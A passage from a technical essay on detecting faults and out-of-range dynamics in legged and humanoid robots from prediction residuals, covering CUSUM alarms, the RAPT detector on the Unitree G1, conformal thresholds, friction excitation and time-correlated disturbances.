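For Gaussian errors, $D_t^2$ has the same chi-square distribution. *GeMuCo* (2024), a method by which robots learn how their own sensors and commands relate, detects anomalies in this way. Accounting for correlations between channels may matter less than scaling each channel. On the crane, Beddow and colleagues got an average precision of 0.83 with plain Euclidean distance, 0.92 after dividing each channel by its spread, and 0.92 with the full covariance. With camera data, the figures were 0.67, 0.75 and 0.77. These scores also draw on an estimate of the crane's hidden parameters.

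An alarm can use the largest absolute error instead of the sum of squared errors, which makes it better at detecting a fault at one joint but worse at detecting one that disturbs the whole body slightly. Suppose there are 30 independent channels and the engineer accepts 3.4 false alarms per million checks. The sum then needs a threshold of about 79, and the largest error needs one of about 5.3 standard deviations. If a single joint is off by 6 standard deviations, the sum averages only 65, below its threshold, but the largest error triggers the alarm. If all 30 channels are off by 2, the sum is 120 and triggers the alarm, but the largest error is only 2 and does not.

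### Accumulating evidence over time

A steady bias, such as one from extra payload, may be too small to notice in one sample but obvious over a few seconds. The standard tool for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954. For upward shifts in one channel it is

$$C_t=\max\left(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k\right),\qquad C_0=0$$

with an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A mirror-image sum watches for downward shifts. The allowance $k$ is subtracted at every step, so on a healthy robot the sum keeps falling back to zero. Under a steady shift $\delta$ larger than $k$, it climbs by $\delta-k$ per step on average.

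The best allowance is half the shift of interest. For a Gaussian error whose mean moves from 0 to $\delta$, the log of the likelihood ratio between "shifted" and "normal" is $\delta(z_t-\delta/2)$. With this allowance, the recursion adds up the same quantity, apart from the constant factor $\delta$. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) defines the CUSUM statistic as the largest such ratio over all possible change times. Resetting at zero makes it unnecessary to search over those times, because it drops starting points whose summed log ratio has turned negative.

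Accumulating squared errors or negative log-likelihoods discards the sign of the error, and so loses most of the evidence for a small, steady bias. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations moves the average of $z$ by half the normal standard deviation of $z$, but moves the average of $z^2$ by only 0.18 of the normal standard deviation of $z^2$.

### A worked example at 50 Hz

Suppose a single channel is checked 50 times a second, its errors are independent and Gaussian, and a fault permanently shifts their mean by 0.5 standard deviations. One alarm goes off when a single scaled error exceeds 4.5. On a healthy robot, each sample has a $3.4\times10^{-6}$ probability of exceeding 4.5, so a false alarm occurs about once in 294,000 samples, or every 98 minutes. After the shift, an error has to exceed the new mean by only 4.0, which has a probability of $3.2\times10^{-5}$. This happens about once in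 31,600 samples, so the alarm takes 10.5 minutes on average to detect the fault.

The other alarm is a CUSUM with allowance 0.25 and limit 20. For its average run length, meaning the average number of samples before it alarms, Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation due to David Siegmund:

$$\text{ARL}=\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2},\qquad \Delta=\delta-k,\quad b=h+1.166$$

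Here $b=21.166$. With no shift, $\Delta=-0.25$ and $-2\Delta b=10.583$, so the run length is $(e^{10.583}-10.583-1)/0.125\approx315{,}600$ samples, or 105 minutes. With the shift, $\Delta=+0.25$ and the exponential term is nearly zero, so the run length is $9.583/0.125\approx77$ samples, or 1.5 seconds. At nearly the same false-alarm rate, the CUSUM detects the shift about 400 times faster.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Single sample above 4.5 | CUSUM, allowance 0.25, limit 20 |
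|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 98 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 0.1 | 62 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.5 | 10.5 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| 1 | 86 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 4 | 0.06 seconds | 0.11 seconds |

For very large shifts the single-sample alarm is slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both. Because the CUSUM is sensitive to small faults, it is also sensitive to small modeling errors. A model that is wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation on a healthy robot produces the shift in the 0.1 row, and the CUSUM then raises a false alarm every four minutes.

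Watching many channels delays the alarm only slightly. Thirty channels, each with an upward and a downward sum, make 60 sums. With a limit of 20, these would give a false alarm about every 1.75 minutes. Raising the limit to about 28 restores the 105 minutes between false alarms and lengthens the average delay only to 2.2 seconds.

### Correlated errors and the gait cycle

These figures assume that each error is independent of the one before, which is rarely true on a walking robot. A model that underestimates knee friction, for example, errs in the same direction for as long as the knee keeps bending. Suppose successive errors have a correlation of 0.8, which decays geometrically as the errors get further apart in time. Sums of many errors then have three times the standard deviation of sums of independent ones, and the CUSUM from the example raises a false alarm every few seconds. To restore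 the rate of one false alarm every 105 minutes, the engineer has to raise the limit to about 150, which increases the average delay in detecting the half-deviation shift from 1.5 seconds to about 11.

Subtracting the predictable part of each error, 0.8 times the previous one, makes the errors independent, but it also shrinks the shift from half a standard deviation to a sixth of one, so the delay stays about the same. The formula for the run length does not apply directly to correlated errors. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) derives two-dimensional integral equations for this case and solves them by random simulation. A robot engineer can more simply run the CUSUM over many hours of normal walking, real or simulated, and raise the limit until false alarms are rare enough.

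The gait cycle causes a different problem, since errors are much larger when a foot strikes the ground than in mid-swing. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3 during the tenth of the cycle around foot strike and one third the rest of the time, their overall standard deviation would be exactly 1. A threshold of 4.5 would look strict, but it would be only 1.5 standard deviations at foot strike, so a healthy robot would set off the alarm about every three seconds. The same threshold would be 13.5 standard deviations in mid-swing, where a fault would have to be enormous to set off the alarm.

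The remedy is a separate spread or threshold for each part of the cycle. *Recovering from External Disturbances in Online Manipulation through State-Dependent Revertive Recovery Policies* (2017) did this for a robot arm. Its monitor adds up the log-likelihood of the sensor readings during a movement and compares the total at each time step with a threshold, which is the normal mean for that step minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Resetting the total after a recovery caused false alarms at the start of the next movement, where the total no longer matched the normal pattern. A walking robot would have the same problem after a stumble that put its gait out of step with the stored thresholds.

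### RAPT on a humanoid robot

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most thoroughly tested alarms of this kind, built for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. It uses a recurrent network trained only on normal runs in simulation. The network compresses the robot's recent sensor readings and outputs a mean and a spread for each channel, from which RAPT computes the negative log-likelihood of the actual reading. The network models normal behavior more than pure dynamics, although it may also take the action as input for tasks such as walking. RAPT checks the readings 50 times a second, and each check takes about 1.6 milliseconds.

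RAPT raises an alarm if any of three tests fails. The per-channel gate compares each channel's score with the highest value from a calibration run plus five standard deviations. The global gate compares the average over all channels with its own highest calibration value plus three standard deviations:

$$\ell_{t,i}>\tau_i^{\max}+5\sigma_i\ \text{ for some } i\qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar\ell_t>\tau_{\text{global}}+3\sigma_{\text{global}}$$

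Here $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_{\text{global}}$ are the spreads of the scores during calibration, not the spreads the network predicts. A range check then flags any reading outside the interval seen in normal operation, widened by 5% in simulation and 20% on hardware. Munn and colleagues chose the maximum plus a margin because joint velocities and similar signals have occasional harmless spikes, which would trigger a percentile threshold too often across a hundred or more channels. None of the gates accumulates scores over time, so only the network's memory carries information from one moment to the next.

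In simulation they measured the share of faulty episodes caught when 0.5% of normal episodes set off an alarm, and RAPT's share was 37% higher than that of the best competing detector. The dataset they released with the work, *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark*, adds a smaller evaluation with two amounts of training data:

| Simulated task | Main evaluation | Released data, 1.2 million training steps | Released data, 300,000 training steps |
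|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.74 | 0.704 | 0.565 |
| Imitating a recorded dance (Dance-102) | 0.67 | 0.695 | 0.605 |
| Imitating "Gangnam Style" | 0.75 | 0.631 | 0.612 |

The walking row shows that AUROC may be a poor measure of whether an alarm is usable. With four times the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.891 to 0.911, while the share of faults caught at the strict threshold rose from 0.565 to 0.704. A walking episode lasts up to 20 seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per episode means roughly one false alarm in 67 minutes. Such a strict threshold is also hard to estimate reliably. On the Gangnam task, about 300 normal episodes were too few because one or two near-falls determined the result, so the team extended the set to 837.

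Changed dynamics account for only a small part of these scores. Ten of the 14 fault types in the released simulations corrupt the readings or commands, for instance by freezing a sensor or swapping two channels. The other four are altered actuators, altered friction, pushes or payloads, and an unusual starting position.

The July 2026 revision of the study reports 78 runs on a real G1, of which 63 were faulty and 15 normal:

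| Detector | Faulty runs caught, of 63 | False alarms, of 15 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with the range check | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
| LSTM-VAE, a recurrent reconstruction network | 18 | 2 |
| SVDD, which learns a boundary around normal data | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation forest, which looks for easily separated points | 16 | 2 |

The one false alarm in 15 runs came in a deliberately difficult ten-minute run. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32% of runs, so the hardware tests are weak evidence about false alarms. The 89% detection rate is more certain, but some of the faults were easy to detect. According to *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark*, several recordings last only 1 to 22 steps, less than half a second, because the fault threw the robot off balance at once. That leaves little time for an alarm to prevent anything.

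Six of the seven faulty runs that RAPT with the range check missed may have involved physical disturbances. On a subset of 27 runs that were long enough for one more detector, it caught 18 of 24 faulty runs, so it caught 38 of the other 39. The public dataset also contains 39 faulty hardware runs, covering faults such as delayed commands, weakened or failed motors, sensor noise and changed footwear. It leaves out the pushes, payloads, collisions and soft ground, which must make up the remaining 24. If these are the same 24 runs as in the subset, six of the misses were physical disturbances. This inference relies on matching counts, and the two groups may differ.

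Munn and colleagues trained 48 variants of the network, varying seven design choices, to find out which ones mattered. Scoring by the largest channel instead of the average had the biggest effect, raising the share of faults caught from 0.400 to 0.543. Predicting a spread along with the mean raised it from 0.431 to 0.534, and giving the network a memory raised it from 0.435 to 0.520. Training the network to predict the next reading rather than reconstruct the current one made almost no difference on average (0.491 against 0.486), although prediction worked better for walking and reconstruction worked better for imitation and manipulation. In tests on the released data, using different formulas for the threshold margin changed the result by less than 0.01.

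After an alarm, RAPT also tries to identify the cause. It traces the score back through the preceding 200 steps to find the readings that contributed most, then passes these and a summary of the joint movements to a language model, which picks one of 21 categories. The model picked the right category for 12 of 16 recorded failures, and for 14 when it also received a camera image. RAPT had already detected all 16 failures, so these results don't cover the ones it missed.

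### When a maximum hurts

*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Barak Or, 2026) seems to contradict the result in favor of the maximum, though on a different task. It used recordings of PushT, in which a small round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table. The monitor received only the pusher's position and commanded goal, in windows of 32 steps. The test set had 700 normal windows and 5,250 in which a program had edited either the positions or the goals, for example by delaying the motion or reversing the order of some goals. Five networks predicted each next position.

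| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Largest one-step error against the average prediction | 0.982 |
| The same error divided by the networks' disagreement | 0.972 |
| Maximum of the divided error, position changes and goal changes | 0.957 |
| Disagreement among the networks | 0.828 |
| Position changes alone | 0.592 |

RAPT takes the maximum of the same kind of score across joints, measuring each joint against its own normal level. The combined PushT score instead takes the maximum of the prediction error and measures of how abruptly the positions and goals change. Abrupt position changes are a poor sign of tampering (AUROC 0.592), so a normal window with one quick movement can outrank an altered window with a moderate prediction error. The best PushT score also uses a maximum, the largest error among the 32 steps.

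The number of channels probably matters too. The walking version of RAPT has 96, and a 6-standard-deviation error in one of them raises the average squared error by about 2.5 times its normal spread. PushT has only two coordinates, so the same error in one of them raises the average by 17.5 times its normal spread, and averaging barely masks it.

Dividing the prediction error by a spread also helped RAPT and the crane monitor but slightly hurt on PushT. RAPT and the crane monitor divide by the noise their models predict. Or's study divided by the disagreement among networks, which tends to grow on unfamiliar inputs and so may have lowered the score on some of the altered windows. The gap between 0.982 and 0.957 comes from a single run with overlapping windows, so it may not be precise. The edits also created a direct mismatch between commands and motion, which favors any score based on prediction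 error. The test did not include altered physics.

For a walking robot, taking a maximum over joints is a good default. Any other kind of quantity should go into the alarm only if it improves detection in tests. Quantities that don't can still be logged because they may help explain an alarm later.

### Calibrating in simulation or on the robot

A healthy robot never matches its simulator exactly, because its sensor noise, friction and delays all differ somewhat. If the alarm's thresholds come from simulation, this constant mismatch adds to the error that the alarm measures. If real knee friction shifted the scaled residual by 1.5 standard deviations, the CUSUM from the earlier example would raise a false alarm in about a third of a second, and again after every reset.

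Munn and colleagues avoid such constant alarms by recalibrating on the real robot. They run the policy briefly under normal conditions (2.3 minutes in the released walking data) and set the thresholds from that run. The alarm then measures departures from the robot's condition during that run, so any fault already present counts as normal. This matters a great deal when the alarm is meant to detect dynamics outside the training range. If a policy was trained on motors at 90% to 110% of nominal strength and the robot's motors deliver 85%, the recalibrated thresholds will miss a shortfall that the simulation thresholds may well reveal. While setting up the robot, the team used RAPT to discover that the control gains in its wrists were too low. Calibrating with those gains could have hidden the mistake.

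An engineer can have both by keeping the two calibrations separate. The standing gap in channel $i$ is

$$g_i=\frac{\mu_i^{\text{robot}}-\mu_i^{\text{sim}}}{\sigma_i^{\text{sim}}}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average residual over normal walking and $\sigma_i$ its spread. Before the robot goes into service, the engineer inspects these gaps and investigates the large ones. The hardware thresholds then take over for daily use. If the simulated runs cover the whole training range, a large gap suggests that the robot lies outside it. If they use only nominal settings, a large gap may still be within range.

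The hardware calibration needs more data than it usually gets. After 2.3 minutes without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3 false alarms a minute, at 95% confidence. RAPT compensates for the missing data with a margin of five standard deviations, which is a guess, and Munn and colleagues acknowledge that a more cautious threshold delays some alarms and misses others. Normal conditions also change. Beddow and colleagues, who calibrate on ten normal runs, warn that a robot moving onto new terrain may set off false alarms. They suggest updating the reference data periodically, but an update made while a fault is developing would include the fault in what counts as normal.

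### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction replaces the guessed margin with a guarantee that does not depend on the errors being Gaussian. The engineer collects $n$ scores from normal operation, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses one of them as the threshold:

$$\tau=S_{(k)},\quad k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad P(S_{\text{new}}>\tau)\le\alpha$$

With 999 scores and $\alpha=0.01$, for instance, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If a new score comes from the same normal conditions as the others, it is equally likely to land at any rank among the 1,000, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1%. This argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability.

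The guarantee covers only false alarms. Normal recordings do not show how large errors will be during a fault, so they cannot be used to guarantee how many faults the alarm will catch. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* nonetheless claims to guarantee a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$. Its detector has five networks that each reconstruct the next state, and it raises an alarm when all five errors exceed the $\delta$ quantile of normal errors. With $\delta=0.05$, this threshold is the 5th percentile. A single network would then flag at least 95% of faults if faults never produce smaller errors than normal motion, but it would also flag about 95% of normal steps. The paper concedes that a high guaranteed rate brings many false alarms and uses five networks to reduce them, but requiring all five to agree also makes the detector miss more faults.

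AUROC measures how well the detector ranks faults above normal operation, and it does not depend on the threshold. When physical parameters such as gravity or mass changed, the detector's AUROC was 0.714 on a simulated lunar lander (PEDM scored 0.632), 0.860 on a four-legged robot (0.853), 0.696 on a pendulum (0.700) and 0.737 on a pole balanced on a cart (0.647).

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy on a walking robot. Consecutive errors resemble each other, so 7,000 samples from one 2.3-minute walk carry far less information than 7,000 separate trials. The PushT study has a milder version of this problem because some of its windows come from the same recording. For that reason, Or presents the study's threshold, the 571st of 600 normal scores, as a description of the calibration sample.

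Treating each run as one data point avoids the correlation between scores within a run. The engineer records the highest score from each normal run and applies the formula to those maxima. The guarantee then covers the false-alarm rate per run, for runs of similar length. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a related system that calibrates its thresholds on a small set of successful runs. It raises an alarm only when two scores, each aggregated over a short window, both exceed their thresholds. With $n$ normal runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the formula can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$, which is 4.8% for 20 runs. Guaranteeing the 0.5% per episode used in RAPT's simulations takes at least 199 normal runs.

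Even with 199 runs, the guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. If the engineer records them all with cool motors on a laboratory floor, the guarantee doesn't cover a run on carpet on a hot afternoon, even if the policy's training included both conditions.

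## Which effects prediction errors reveal and which they miss

A threshold can only catch an effect that reaches the residual, and some out-of-range conditions leave no trace there at all. Let $p$ be a physical parameter such as payload or friction, $p_0$ its nominal value, and $C$ the selection of quantities that the sensors measure. A change in $p$ then adds

$$\delta_t = C\left[f(s_t,a_t;p)-f(s_t,a_t;p_0)\right]\approx C\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial p}\,(p-p_0)$$

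to the residual. For an alarm to respond, the change has to alter the motion that follows a given state and action, it has to do so in a measured channel, and the difference has to stand out from the sensor noise and the model's own error. The derivative also depends on the state and the action, so the robot has to move in a way that makes the parameter matter. This is the same excitation that Isermann's motor estimates needed.

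Whether a monitor detects a change can depend on which variable it measures. In *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, a small mass stuck to one propeller of a test rig altered the pitch angle but not the elevation angle, so a monitor reading only elevation would have missed it.

In the lunar-lander benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, PEDM detected large distortions of the dynamics more reliably than small ones. When it caught 95% of the distorted steps, it also flagged 17% of normal steps if the distortion made changes of state 2.2 times their normal size, and 70% if it made them 1.15 times their normal size.

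Detecting the benchmark's fault in a single engine command requires excitation, because the fault appears only when the main engine fires. PEDM scored an AUROC of only 0.636 on this fault and never raised its alarm in the 334 steps after the fault began. But the scoring counts all of those steps as faulty, even those with the engine off. If a detector is perfect on the share $\varphi$ of steps in which the engine fires and guesses on the rest, its AUROC is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varphi}{2}$. A score of 0.636 would then mean that the engine fired in 27% of the steps. The low score may be due more to missing excitation than to a weak detector.

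More vigorous movement does not always make a fault easier to detect, because the model's errors usually grow with it. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) states that a larger command helps only if the fault's effect grows faster than the detection threshold, which has to allow for model error. Suppose a torque model can be wrong by 1 newton-metre plus 10% of the commanded torque, and the threshold is set to that amount. A motor that delivers 80% of its command falls short by 20%, which exceeds the threshold once the command is above 10 newton-metres. If the motor delivers 92%, the 8% shortfall stays below the threshold at every command.

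### Floor friction

Friction is the clearest case of an effect that needs excitation. *Contact Surface Estimation via Haptic Perception* (2020) uses the standard condition for a foot to stay in place on a surface with friction coefficient $\mu$:

$$\sqrt{F_x^2+F_y^2}\;\le\;\mu F_z$$

Here $F_x$ and $F_y$ are the sideways forces and $F_z$ is the downward force. When an A1 trots, two feet carry its weight, at about 60 newtons each. If each foot also pushes sideways with 15 newtons, the ratio of sideways to downward force is 0.25. Both feet hold on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and on one with a coefficient of 1.0, because the ratio is below both coefficients, so the robot moves identically on the two floors. At 21 newtons the ratio is 0.35, so the feet slide on the first floor but still hold on the second.

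Until a foot slides, the residual is exactly the same on either floor, so accumulating errors over an hour does not help tell the floors apart. Walking without a slip shows only that the friction coefficient is at least as high as the largest ratio of tangential to normal force so far. Robotic hands can do better, according to *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026), because touch sensors detect the small local movements that precede a slip. Legged robots commonly rely on joint, inertial and foot-pressure sensors, and infer lost traction when a foot that should be still moves.

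Methods that estimate the friction coefficient $\mu$ have the same problem. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (2025), which reports tests on the KAIST HOUND quadruped, adjusts $\mu$ in a simulator until the simulated motion matches the real one. While the foot doesn't slip, the derivative of the motion with respect to $\mu$ is zero, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower $\mu$. The method substitutes a smoothed derivative, which speeds up the search but can't distinguish two floors on which the robot moved identically.

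The A1's training range for friction runs from 0.05 to 4.5. If a floor's friction is 0.03, almost any step will reveal that it is out of range. A friction of 5 would go undetected in ordinary walking, but the miss is harmless because the feet hold just as they would at 4.5. The worrying cases are floors between these extremes, on which the robot walks normally until it has to brake or turn sharply. A gentle gait makes a slip less likely but also provides less evidence about the floor's friction.

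An engineer can create the excitation on purpose. In *Contact Surface Estimation via Haptic Perception*, the robot stands on three legs and rubs the surface with the fourth foot. It first assumes a high friction coefficient, then lowers the estimate whenever the foot slips. A slip in slow walking may also be harmless enough to serve as a warning. In a simulation from *On Terrain-Aware Locomotion for Legged Robots* (2022), a quadruped crawled at 0.11 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4 while its controller assumed 1.0. Its feet slipped only a limited amount. When the assumed value was gradually corrected, the slips stopped and the robot could crawl at 0.16 metres per second.

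### Tracking error and the residual

Tracking error is the difference between commanded and actual motion, for example between the requested and measured body height. Feedback affects tracking error and the prediction residual differently, though the two are easy to confuse.

The loaded knee described at the beginning needs 16.5 newton-metres instead of 11. The policy can return it to its old angle by moving the target 0.1 radians further out, which restores normal body height and brings the tracking error to zero. Given the new target, a model of the unloaded robot calculates 5.5 newton-metres more torque than the knee would need without the load. If the leg's effective inertia at the knee is 0.25 kg·m², the model predicts a velocity of 0.22 radians per second after 0.01 seconds. The knee is actually still, so this prediction error recurs at every step while the robot stands with the load.

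An autopilot masked the effect of ice in the same way on Comair flight 3272 in 1997. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* recounts that the autopilot was countering a growing roll on the ice-coated aircraft when it disconnected, and that all 29 people aboard died in the crash that followed. *Comair Findings*, from the NTSB's investigation, concludes that pilots flying by hand would likely have noticed the extra force needed on the control wheel.

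A feedback loop can hide an effect from the residual unless the model takes the loop's output as input. The A1's joint controller acts like a simple spring, so a loaded joint stays visibly short of its target. If the controller had an integral term, it would keep adding torque until the joint reached the target. A model that receives only the target would predict that the joint reaches it, so the prediction error would soon disappear even with the load still on. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) calls a persistent fault strongly detectable if it keeps the residual away from zero rather than disturbing it only briefly. With the integral term, a load on a standing robot would no longer be strongly detectable. Giving the model the motor torque as input would restore the lasting error.

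A robot can lose some of its torque reserve without producing a prediction error. *On Terrain-Aware Locomotion for Legged Robots* also describes a simulated crawl in which one knee could deliver at most 26 newton-metres, and the controller compensated with more torque at the hip. A model that receives both torques should predict the resulting motion correctly. Detecting that the leg was closer to its limits would require logging the torques.

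### Predictors that absorb the change

So far the model has been fixed and has looked only at the current state and action. A predictor that reads a window of recent motion can work out from it how strongly the robot has been responding to its commands. If its training data come from simulations with many different payloads, inferring the payload lowers its training error, so it learns to do so. In effect it computes

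$$\hat f(h_t,a_t)\approx \mathbb{E}\left[f(s_t,a_t;p)\mid h_t\right]$$

where $h_t$ is the recent history. When someone adds a load, the prediction error rises, the load's effects fill the window, and the error falls again while the load is still there.

A history-based model predicts well for loads within its training range, so its errors don't set off a range alarm there, but it may also predict well outside the range. Suppose a 12 kg robot with 9 kg on its back pushes off the ground with 240 newtons, which accelerates it upward at 1.6 m/s². A model fixed at zero payload predicts 10.2 m/s² and is wrong by 8.6. A history-based model whose inferred payload stops at 6 kg predicts 3.5 and is wrong by 1.9. This error is smaller, but it appears only beyond the range. A history-based model that extrapolates correctly to 9 kg has no error. Nothing in the training determines whether a network will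 stop at 6 kg or extrapolate, so an engineer has to test it with simulated loads above the range.

A predictor absorbs changes in physics when it has both a history window and varied training data. Memory alone is not enough. Danesh and Fern's detector got better at noticing changed physics when given a memory, probably because its training runs all had the same physics, so it was never rewarded for inferring any other.

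*ε-WM* (2026) describes a world model designed to adapt when a robot picks up an unknown payload or loses a joint. The model contains several expert networks, and each one's prediction error updates a fast and a slow internal state. The errors also shift weight toward the experts that best fit the new dynamics. Because adaptation begins as soon as a prediction fails, the model is better for planning, but it is a worse alarm because adapting reduces the errors an alarm would detect. An engineer can run a frozen copy alongside the model and monitor the copy's errors instead.

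How quickly a predictor adjusts to a change probably depends on whether the change is gradual or sudden. Babu (2026), in *Structured Action-Effect Observables for Residual RL under Hidden Actuator Drift*, froze a walking policy and trained a small network to correct its commands based on recent commands and their effects. On a simulated two-legged walker whose actuators drifted gradually, one version of the network raised the episode's score by 1,142 points. In three abrupt switches that Babu highlights, the score instead fell by 80 to 344 points. Most of these results come from three training runs, the actuator faults differed, and the network corrected commands rather than predicting motion. Still, the results suggest that recent history is enough to follow a gradual change but leaves a period of error after a sudden one.

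That period may be too short for a cumulative alarm. At 50 checks a second, a half-second window holds 25 samples. The CUSUM from the worked example needs an average of 77 samples to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and 27 to detect a shift of a full standard deviation, so the predictor could adapt to either shift before the alarm goes off. A single-sample alarm is more useful here, and it should stay on until someone resets it.

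### Slow drift and repeated recalibration

Recalibration can absorb a change over days, much as a history window does over a shorter time. Suppose gear wear shifts a scaled residual by 0.01 standard deviations a day, and an engineer resets the zero point every morning. By evening, the average time between the CUSUM's alarms has fallen from 105 minutes to about 75, which nobody is likely to notice. After 50 days, the total shift is half a standard deviation. The CUSUM would catch that in about 1.5 seconds if it still used the original zero point, but the daily resets keep it from ever doing so. The engineer can still detect the drift by saving each morning's average and comparing it with the first.

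Even without recalibration, a detectable slow change can go unreported if the alarm threshold is too high. PEDM, the best detector of gradual drift on the lunar lander, raised its alarm an average of 326 steps after the drift began, out of a possible 334. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score from normal validation data, and the drifting scores rarely exceeded it. A detector that summarizes the last few readings with simple statistics ranked the steps less well (0.799 against PEDM's 0.869) but raised its alarm after 81 steps. In a later study, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. However, the disturbances were different, and about 5% of normal steps also set off the alarm, which would mean five false alarms a second at 100 checks a second.

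### Sensor faults, pushes and changed physics

A residual is the difference between a sensor reading and a prediction made from earlier readings, so a faulty sensor can produce a residual as easily as a heavy load can. The residual's pattern over time helps to tell the two causes apart. If a joint-angle reading jumps by 0.05 radians and keeps that offset, the residual is 0.05 radians for one step. After that, the current and next readings contain the same offset, so it mostly cancels. Extra random noise in the angle reading produces errors of the form $n_{t+1}-n_t$, where $n_t$ is the noise at step $t$, because each noisy reading is the outcome of one prediction and the starting point for the next. Successive errors then have a correlation of −0.5 and tend to alternate in sign, whereas a payload pushes them in the same direction.

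Delayed readings are harder to recognize. The robot's old states are plausible and follow one another normally, so the only mismatch is with the more recent actions, and that mismatch is small if the commands change slowly. PEDM scored 0.697 when Mittag and colleagues delayed the lander's observations, and no other detector in that benchmark scored higher.

A push is an external force, not a change in the robot's own dynamics. A short push causes a burst of errors that ends with the contact, although the hardware runs that RAPT missed may include pushes. While the robot stands still, a steady push can be impossible to tell from a load. Pressing down with 49 newtons has the same effect on the knees as a 5 kg payload. If the robot accelerates upward at 2 m/s², the payload requires another 10 newtons of force, but the constant push requires no more. Such aliasing, where two causes produce the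 same observed motion, also occurs between motor strength and payload.

Gross damage is easy to detect, but the cause of the alarm can be unclear. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni, 2026) reports 170 trials of a real quadruped, 100 of them with a leg missing. A network trained on the intact robot learned to compress and reconstruct each leg's position, velocity and two motor currents. Large reconstruction errors flagged 99.9% of samples with the left front leg missing and 96.9% with the right front leg missing, but also about 16% and 18% of healthy samples. The damaged robot used a special three-legged gait and the network had no action input, so some of the detections may be due to the unfamiliar gait rather than the missing leg.

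### Disturbances correlated in time

Many real disturbances, such as a smudge on a camera lens or a damaged joint, persist from one moment to the next. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* argues that these disturbances may barely affect any single transition, so detectors that check the error of one prediction at a time will miss them.

To test this, Nasvytis and colleagues trained policies in simulations with random noise at three strengths, which reduced the policy's reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. At a random moment in each test episode, they changed the noise so that each value depended on the value either one or two steps earlier, but kept the size of the noise the same. In some tests the noise affected only the readings, and in others it altered the state and so changed the dynamics.

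Their own detector, DEXTER, works directly from the last ten readings of each channel, without making predictions. It computes hundreds of statistics from these readings, such as peaks, medians and correlations over time, and an isolation forest for each channel scores how unusual they are. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduced the statistics to two, the average of the ten readings and a measure of how close the latest reading is to the other nine. The table gives the range of AUROC over the three noise strengths.

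| Where the noise became correlated | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, readings, one step apart | 0.55–0.60 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Cart and pole, readings, two steps apart | 0.51–0.62 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.84–0.89 |
| Reaching arm, readings, one step apart | 0.81–0.87 | 0.67–0.97 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Reaching arm, readings, two steps apart | 0.50–0.51 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.77–0.80 |
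| Cart and pole, state, either spacing | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Reaching arm, state, either spacing | 0.50–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.70–0.87 |

PEDM does poorly almost everywhere, but the table contains only one test of it, because Aljaafari and colleagues used the earlier study's implementation and report identical PEDM scores. Their text says that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy readings, but their results show PEDM ahead in one, at 0.87 against 0.82. DEEDEE's clearest advantage is that it trained in about 2 seconds, while PEDM took 4 minutes and DEXTER took 20. The scores are also slightly inflated, because Nasvytis and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value. Random guessing therefore never scores below 0.5, and a detector whose output drops during a fault can get a high AUROC even though an ordinary alarm, which responds only to high outputs,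 would tend to miss the fault.

A short calculation explains much of the pattern. Suppose the noise $n_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the model's prediction depends on the current reading with weight $A$. The noise then adds $n_{t+1}-A\,n_t$ to the error, which has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(1+A^2-2A\rho_1\right)$$

where $\rho_1$ is the correlation between successive noise values. If values are correlated only at a distance of two steps, $\rho_1$ is zero, and the errors are exactly as large as before. PEDM scores each step by the size of its error, so it has nothing to detect. This fits the reaching arm, where PEDM did well with one-step correlation and no better than guessing with two-step correlation. If $A$ is near zero, even one-step correlation makes no difference. In the study's simplest test, where the reading was pure noise and there was nothing to predict, PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50.

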